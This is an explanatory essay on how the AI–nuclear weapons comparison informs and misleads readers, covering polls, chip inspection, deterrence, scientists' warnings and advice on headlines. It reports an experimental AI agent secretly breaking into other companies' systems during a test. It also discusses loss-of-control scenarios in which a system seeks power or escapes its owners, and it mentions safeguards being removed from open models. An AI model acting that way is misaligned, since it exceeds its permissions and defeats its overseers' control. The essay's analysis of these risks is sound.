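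In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) polled 1,128 Americans, who could again choose up to three causes. Nuclear war still led with 55%, while 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic. Two years of headlines comparing AI to nuclear war had not made nuclear war seem less dangerous.

In a YouGov poll on nuclear weapons, 46% of Americans thought it likely that the United States would get into a nuclear war within ten years. This figure isn't directly comparable with Jain's 27% for extinction by AI, because a country can fight a nuclear war without humanity dying out. People can also dread a nuclear war without thinking it likely, as Italians surveyed during the war in Ukraine did.

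Age differences in concern about AI don't fit easily with the idea that fear of nuclear weapons carries over to AI. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not differ by age. If memories of the Cold War made people fear AI, we might expect older people to be more worried. But older and younger people also differ in many other ways, including how much they use AI.

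### When the question mentions nuclear war

Pollsters can influence answers by naming a danger. YouGov found that people were more likely to say they were concerned about human extinction when the question mentioned a possible cause. This is illogical, because extinction from one particular cause can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, but a named cause gives people something to imagine. In a July 2026 YouGov poll, half of Americans even said they were concerned about Ukraine possessing nuclear weapons, although it has none.

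On 2 and 3 June, days after the 2023 statement was published, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked American adults about the full sentence, including the words "such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

It's hard to know what the 59% were agreeing with. Some must have thought that AI belongs in the same class as nuclear war. Others may have thought that preventing any kind of extinction is a good idea, or assumed there was a reason the statement listed AI alongside such serious risks. People could also agree that AI should be "a global priority" without ranking it above other risks, whereas choosing the single most likely cause of extinction meant rejecting the others. So a majority could endorse the statement in the same year that only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause.

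Listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war seems to have made some people less likely to agree with the statement, since it can lead readers to rank the dangers themselves. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, mentioned by 36%, was that other priorities were more important, and climate change came up particularly often. Rethink Priorities did not test a version without pandemics and nuclear war, so we can't tell whether mentioning them gained the statement more supporters than it lost.

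## Where does the nuclear comparison inform readers, and where does it mislead them?

The nuclear comparison can change readers' minds even where it is wrong about AI. Whether it is sound depends on what a reader concludes from it. For example, a reader may rightly conclude that AI could kill a great many people, but wrongly assume that inspectors could count AI systems as they count warheads.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. For example, both pose catastrophic risks and both have peaceful uses. But private companies lead the development of AI, it is rapidly getting cheaper, and it had not caused mass deaths when the article was published. Klyman and Piliero consider the differences more significant. Since the two lists are equally long, that judgement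 has to rest on which features matter, and this depends on the conclusion a reader draws from the comparison.

### Sudden and visible harm

The dangers that Gibbons lists include someone using AI to release a deadly pathogen or cripple a country's infrastructure. Everyone would notice either disaster, so the picture of a sudden catastrophe fits these uses of AI reasonably well.

But Gibbons also points out that the harm comes after a model's release, when individuals misuse it on a large scale. The day a company puts a dangerous model online, there is nothing as visible as a nuclear explosion. Accidents can be hard to see too. In July 2026 Democracy Now! reported that an experimental OpenAI agent had secretly broken into the systems of several other companies during what was meant to be a controlled test.

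Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), proposed nuclear winter as a better comparison for AI than nuclear war. They think people who equate AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack are using an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger and ignoring what scientists learned later. In the summary published by Stanford FSI, they warn that equating the two encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. They have in mind harms that are already happening, such as AI-powered disinformation and algorithms that polarise social media users.

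The comparison to nuclear winter conveys harm that spreads slowly and indirectly. But nuclear winter would be a far larger disaster than polarisation on social media, so the comparison may exaggerate the harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe. It also doesn't address the risk of extinction, which is what the signatories of the 2023 statement were warning about. The signatories could accept everything Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack say about disinformation and still fear a more capable system.

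Nuclear winter is also less familiar than nuclear war, and scientists are still working out which wars would cause it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that a United Nations panel will submit a study next year on the effects of nuclear war, and that some limited wars might not cause an irreversible winter. A journalist who used the comparison would have to explain nuclear winter before using it to explain anything about AI.

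A nuclear explosion is a poor comparison for gradual harm from AI. A reader who expects a sudden AI disaster like Hiroshima might pay little attention to years of smaller incidents.

### A few states in control

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and AI is also concentrated, at least at the leading edge. Klyman and Piliero wrote that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. According to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, one Taiwanese company dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier.

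However, most organisations that build AI are companies. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The Aspen Institute's *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) also contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, because the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all in the private sector.

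AI also spreads differently from nuclear weapons. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is hard to hide, but anyone can download an openly released model. In 2024 many free models were only one generation behind the best models, and in late 2026 the best free models are still only months behind. Their developers can't recall them, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the models a little further. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who study nuclear policy, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the public release of such a capability has "no comparable analog" in nuclear weapons.

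The comparison works better for individual decision-makers than for states. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons compares this with company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who make decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Company heads have more time to decide than a president under attack, and other people can try to stop them. Still, the comparison can teach readers that too few people have too much power over both technologies.

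The Arrowsmith Press essay *The Sky Did Not Burn* contrasts the nuclear codes, which "were never in your kitchen", with AI, which everyone carries in their pocket. It describes how odd it is that a handful of companies and governments still make the important decisions about AI.

### Things that inspectors can count

According to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), people who apply the term "nuclear inspection" to AI often confuse two different activities. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody is diverting material from a country's civilian energy programme to make weapons. In the other, states check on each other under arms control agreements, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes with remote sensors that detect nuclear tests.

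Advanced chips are the best candidate for an AI equivalent of uranium. Companies need large numbers of them to train the most capable models, and they keep the chips in data centres with visible buildings and power supplies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

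One of the more optimistic works in Hatz's review is Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear arms control. Baker concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

There are good reasons to doubt that tracking chips would control AI as well as tracking uranium controls nuclear weapons. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips to China despite American export controls. Better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. And a trained model is a file, so someone could steal it without moving any chips.

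A country can generate nuclear power without enriching uranium to bomb grade, which gives inspectors a fairly clear threshold to monitor. AI has no such threshold, so even an inspector who found a model might not know what it was for. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Daley's main worry is that the evidence needed to prove compliance can also reveal secrets. Better tools for analysing computer records would help inspectors catch cheating, but also work out things the other side had a right to hide. That could make governments less willing to hand over the records.

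Verifying arms agreements is an old problem. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to check, but they could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

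A reader who thinks nuclear inspection is a solved problem is partly wrong about nuclear weapons as well as AI. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to inspection have been political, and they expect the same for AI. This makes inspection one of the more useful parts of the comparison, as long as readers picture someone counting chips and don't expect the count to cover everything.

### A person who decides

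People decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they also decide whether to build an AI system, release it or ask it for help with a crime. A finger on the button is therefore a reasonable image for AI misuse. It also fits some warnings about AI and nuclear war. Slovic and Lin worry that AI could amplify the mental blind spots of leaders facing a nuclear decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

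The nuclear comparison misleads readers about loss of control, the route to extinction in which no person chooses the outcome. A warhead has no goals and will stay in its silo for decades if people leave it there. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, summarises Geoffrey Hinton's version of the fear about AI. AI systems pursue smaller goals on the way to a final one, and more control would help with almost any final goal, so a system might try to gain control without being told to.

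This difference affects which safeguards a reader thinks of. Klyman and Piliero describe permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an AI equivalent, meaning a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to have. That is a sensible aim, but a literal lock might not be enough, because it only keeps out unauthorised people and the danger here is that the system itself will act without permission.

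OpenAI's rogue agent was nowhere near taking over the world, but it makes the old reply that software only does what people tell it to do much harder to defend. The nuclear comparison is most misleading on this point, because many people who fear extinction from AI fear that it will act in ways nobody told it to, which a bomb can't do.

### Peace through deterrence

Hatz describes two nearly opposite attempts to adapt deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals' credible threats to attack its AI infrastructure would discourage any power from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. Seth Baum and colleagues want to deter such attacks, and suggest that countries could coexist fairly peacefully if they threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. A reader who has only heard that deterrence worked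 in the Cold War can't tell which proposal to support.

Both make some sense. Data centres are large, expensive and easy to damage, so AI powers are vulnerable to one another. Governments that see this may act more cautiously.

Nuclear deterrence depends on both sides staying vulnerable. Daley notes that an AI race might instead give the winner a lasting monopoly, and with it little reason to accept limits. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last longer.

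AI may also have no clear threshold to enforce. AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary argues that having even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. The commentary concedes that superintelligence might change that.

Nuclear deterrence is also supposed to be more stable when the two sides are evenly matched. But Hatz reports a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, because each is tempted to cut corners to get ahead. In the same model, investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner. A threat of retaliation also does not prevent accidents or deter an AI system that has escaped from its owners.

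Even for nuclear weapons, it isn't settled that deterrence works. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Readers who find the Cold War reassuring probably shouldn't feel the same way about AI.

### Scientists who warn in time

Readers can correctly learn from the nuclear comparison that scientists can see a danger coming. The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bomb, and later urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. AI scientists have also given early warnings, and in greater numbers. Democracy Now! reported in July 2026 that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies had called on the American government to support international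 efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI.

It is less clear whether their warnings help. Katja Grace, whose study of Szilárd is in Hatz's review, found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. In 1939, Szilárd and Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, which helped persuade the United States to build one. Common Dreams adds that wartime secrecy suppressed the doubts of the scientists who worked on it, and that the German threat had largely subsided by then. AI researchers can mostly speak in public, which gives them an advantage over those scientists.

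Secrecy failed in another way when Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this as a reason for AI companies not to put off safety research until they are about to build a very powerful system. They might expect a long lead, but rivals could have obtained their key ideas and be close behind.

The motives of people who give warnings further complicate the comparison. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) reviews historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name about American experts in the nuclear age. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin came to be seen as whistleblowers after writing a Scientific American article against a weapon. According to Wilson, their first draft supported the weapon until the magazine's editors persuaded them to oppose it, and both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

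Matias wonders whether the well-funded people who tell frightening stories about future AI want similar money and influence. Such an interest doesn't make a warning false, and Matias admits that independent researchers who call for more evaluation of AI have one too.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

A story about the Manhattan Project shows how a comparison can be helpful on one point and misleading on another. The physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. The Atlantic retold the story in an article headlined "AI Is Like … Nuclear Weapons?"

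Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The physicists then did the calculations, and a 1946 report explained that the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from the reactions, so the fire was unlikely to spread.

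The story makes the idea of AI existential risk easier to take seriously. Teller and Compton were respected physicists, and they thought the possibility of ending the world should be investigated before the first nuclear test.

*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to a 1959 interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million.

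The comparison fails here because the physicists had equations for the energy going into the air and the energy leaving it, so they could compare the two. Nobody has equations for what a superintelligent system would do, so a Compton constant for AI would at present be an opinion expressed as a number. Tegmark could reply that companies would at least have to reveal their assumptions, which would be useful. But readers who expect the kind of answer Teller got will be disappointed.

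The story about the atmosphere may also give readers too much faith in calculations. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) begins a talk about superintelligence with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose yield exceeded the designers' estimate by the equivalent of about 600 Hiroshima bombs. Their equations were good, but they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield. Readers who also know about this test will have a better idea of how experts get things right and wrong.

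In another respect, the story fits AI uncomfortably well, because Compton decided what risk was acceptable for everyone on Earth. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI developers compare their technology's risks to those of the nuclear age but set their own risk limits because legislatures and the public haven't agreed on any.

### What the comparison does for researchers

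Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against critics who think AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for it to be useful. In the 43 works reviewed, authors often made the comparison for purposes other than finding a nuclear policy to copy. Hatz identifies three such purposes, none of which requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely.

The nuclear comparison gives researchers terms such as "deterrence" and "stability", along with theories about when those terms apply. Researchers can use the theories to describe exactly how competition over AI differs from nuclear competition. A reporter writing a short news item has room for the word "deterrence" but seldom for the conditions under which deterrence works, so readers get only the suggestion that it will work.

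The nuclear comparison also provides examples of what not to do. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some researchers conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A reporter could tell that story in two sentences, so a news article has room for the lesson, but readers will only get it if the article mentions that the plan failed. The phrase "an IAEA for AI" suggests that a working model is ready to copy, while most of the researchers who discuss the idea stress the agency's limitations.

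The nuclear comparison is also used to widen the range of policies people will consider. After 1945, serious people proposed that nations give up control of the world's most powerful technology. If that idea was once respectable, an international monopoly on advanced chips may deserve a hearing. The comparison works well for this purpose in a short news item because the reader only has to learn that someone once made the nuclear proposal.

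The nuclear comparison can support racing to build advanced AI as well as it can support restraint. In 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the race "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post from his department: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN."

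Gibbons thinks this is misdirecting policy and argues that the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is roughly the opposite of a crash programme. People who call for a new Manhattan Project also tend to remember that the first one succeeded but forget how briefly the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

*Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people discuss military AI and nuclear weapons, suggests that the shared language narrows the choice of policies. It finds that apocalyptic visions of the two technologies increasingly favour managing the risks and limiting who has the weapons over disarmament or an early ban. This seems to contradict Hatz, but the two may be describing different audiences. The comparison could lead a scholar who has read the radical proposals of 1946 to consider more policies, while someone who knows only that a few countries are allowed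 to have the bomb might consider fewer.

Others defend the comparison as a way to counter complacency. Chakravorti (2026) argued in Foreign Policy that people should consider AI alongside nuclear weapons instead of comparing it to the Industrial Revolution, because early nuclear history also featured brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. This is a good reason to study that history. The podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) draws a more modest lesson from that history, that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

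Hatz's defence is convincing for researchers, who have whole articles to explain what they are borrowing from the nuclear comparison, but much less so for headlines that equate the danger of AI with that of nuclear bombs, because a headline has no room for that explanation.

### Writing the comparison

A week after the 2023 statement, the Columbia Journalism Review interviewed John Mecklin, then editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The interview, *Q&A* (2023), shows why it matters who makes a comparison. The Bulletin's chief executive had recently co-written a Newsweek article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", while one of its own writers had reported on people who thought such warnings were a distraction. Mecklin saw no problem with this, because the Bulletin's contributors had always held varied and sometimes conflicting views. A reporter would therefore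 have been wrong to write that the Bulletin as a whole considers AI the new atomic bomb.

Mecklin also said that experts disagreed about whether superintelligence would ever exist and how long it might take. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's dangers seriously and start managing them. A journalist can encourage that without persuading anyone that AI and nuclear weapons are equally destructive.

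Reporters can avoid most of the problems in this section if they attribute the comparison, say which feature it concerns and mention one important difference. Suppose a reporter has written:

> AI poses a risk on par with nuclear war, experts warn.

A more accurate version would be:

Hundreds of AI researchers, executives and others say preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside preventing nuclear war, but an AI model, unlike a warhead, can be copied.

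The new sentence makes clear who is speaking and that they are comparing priorities, which is the only one of the four possible claims the signatories made. It also gives readers a reason not to assume that methods for controlling warheads will work for AI.

The best difference to mention depends on the story. In a story about inspections, it might be that someone can steal a trained model without taking any chips. In one about losing control of AI, it would be that a bomb doesn't act on its own. Reporters should choose the difference that corrects the mistake their readers are most likely to make, though for now they have to guess which mistake that is.

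The longer sentence is also duller and won't fit in a headline. A headline writer can instead leave out the nuclear comparison, as the BBC did with "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn".
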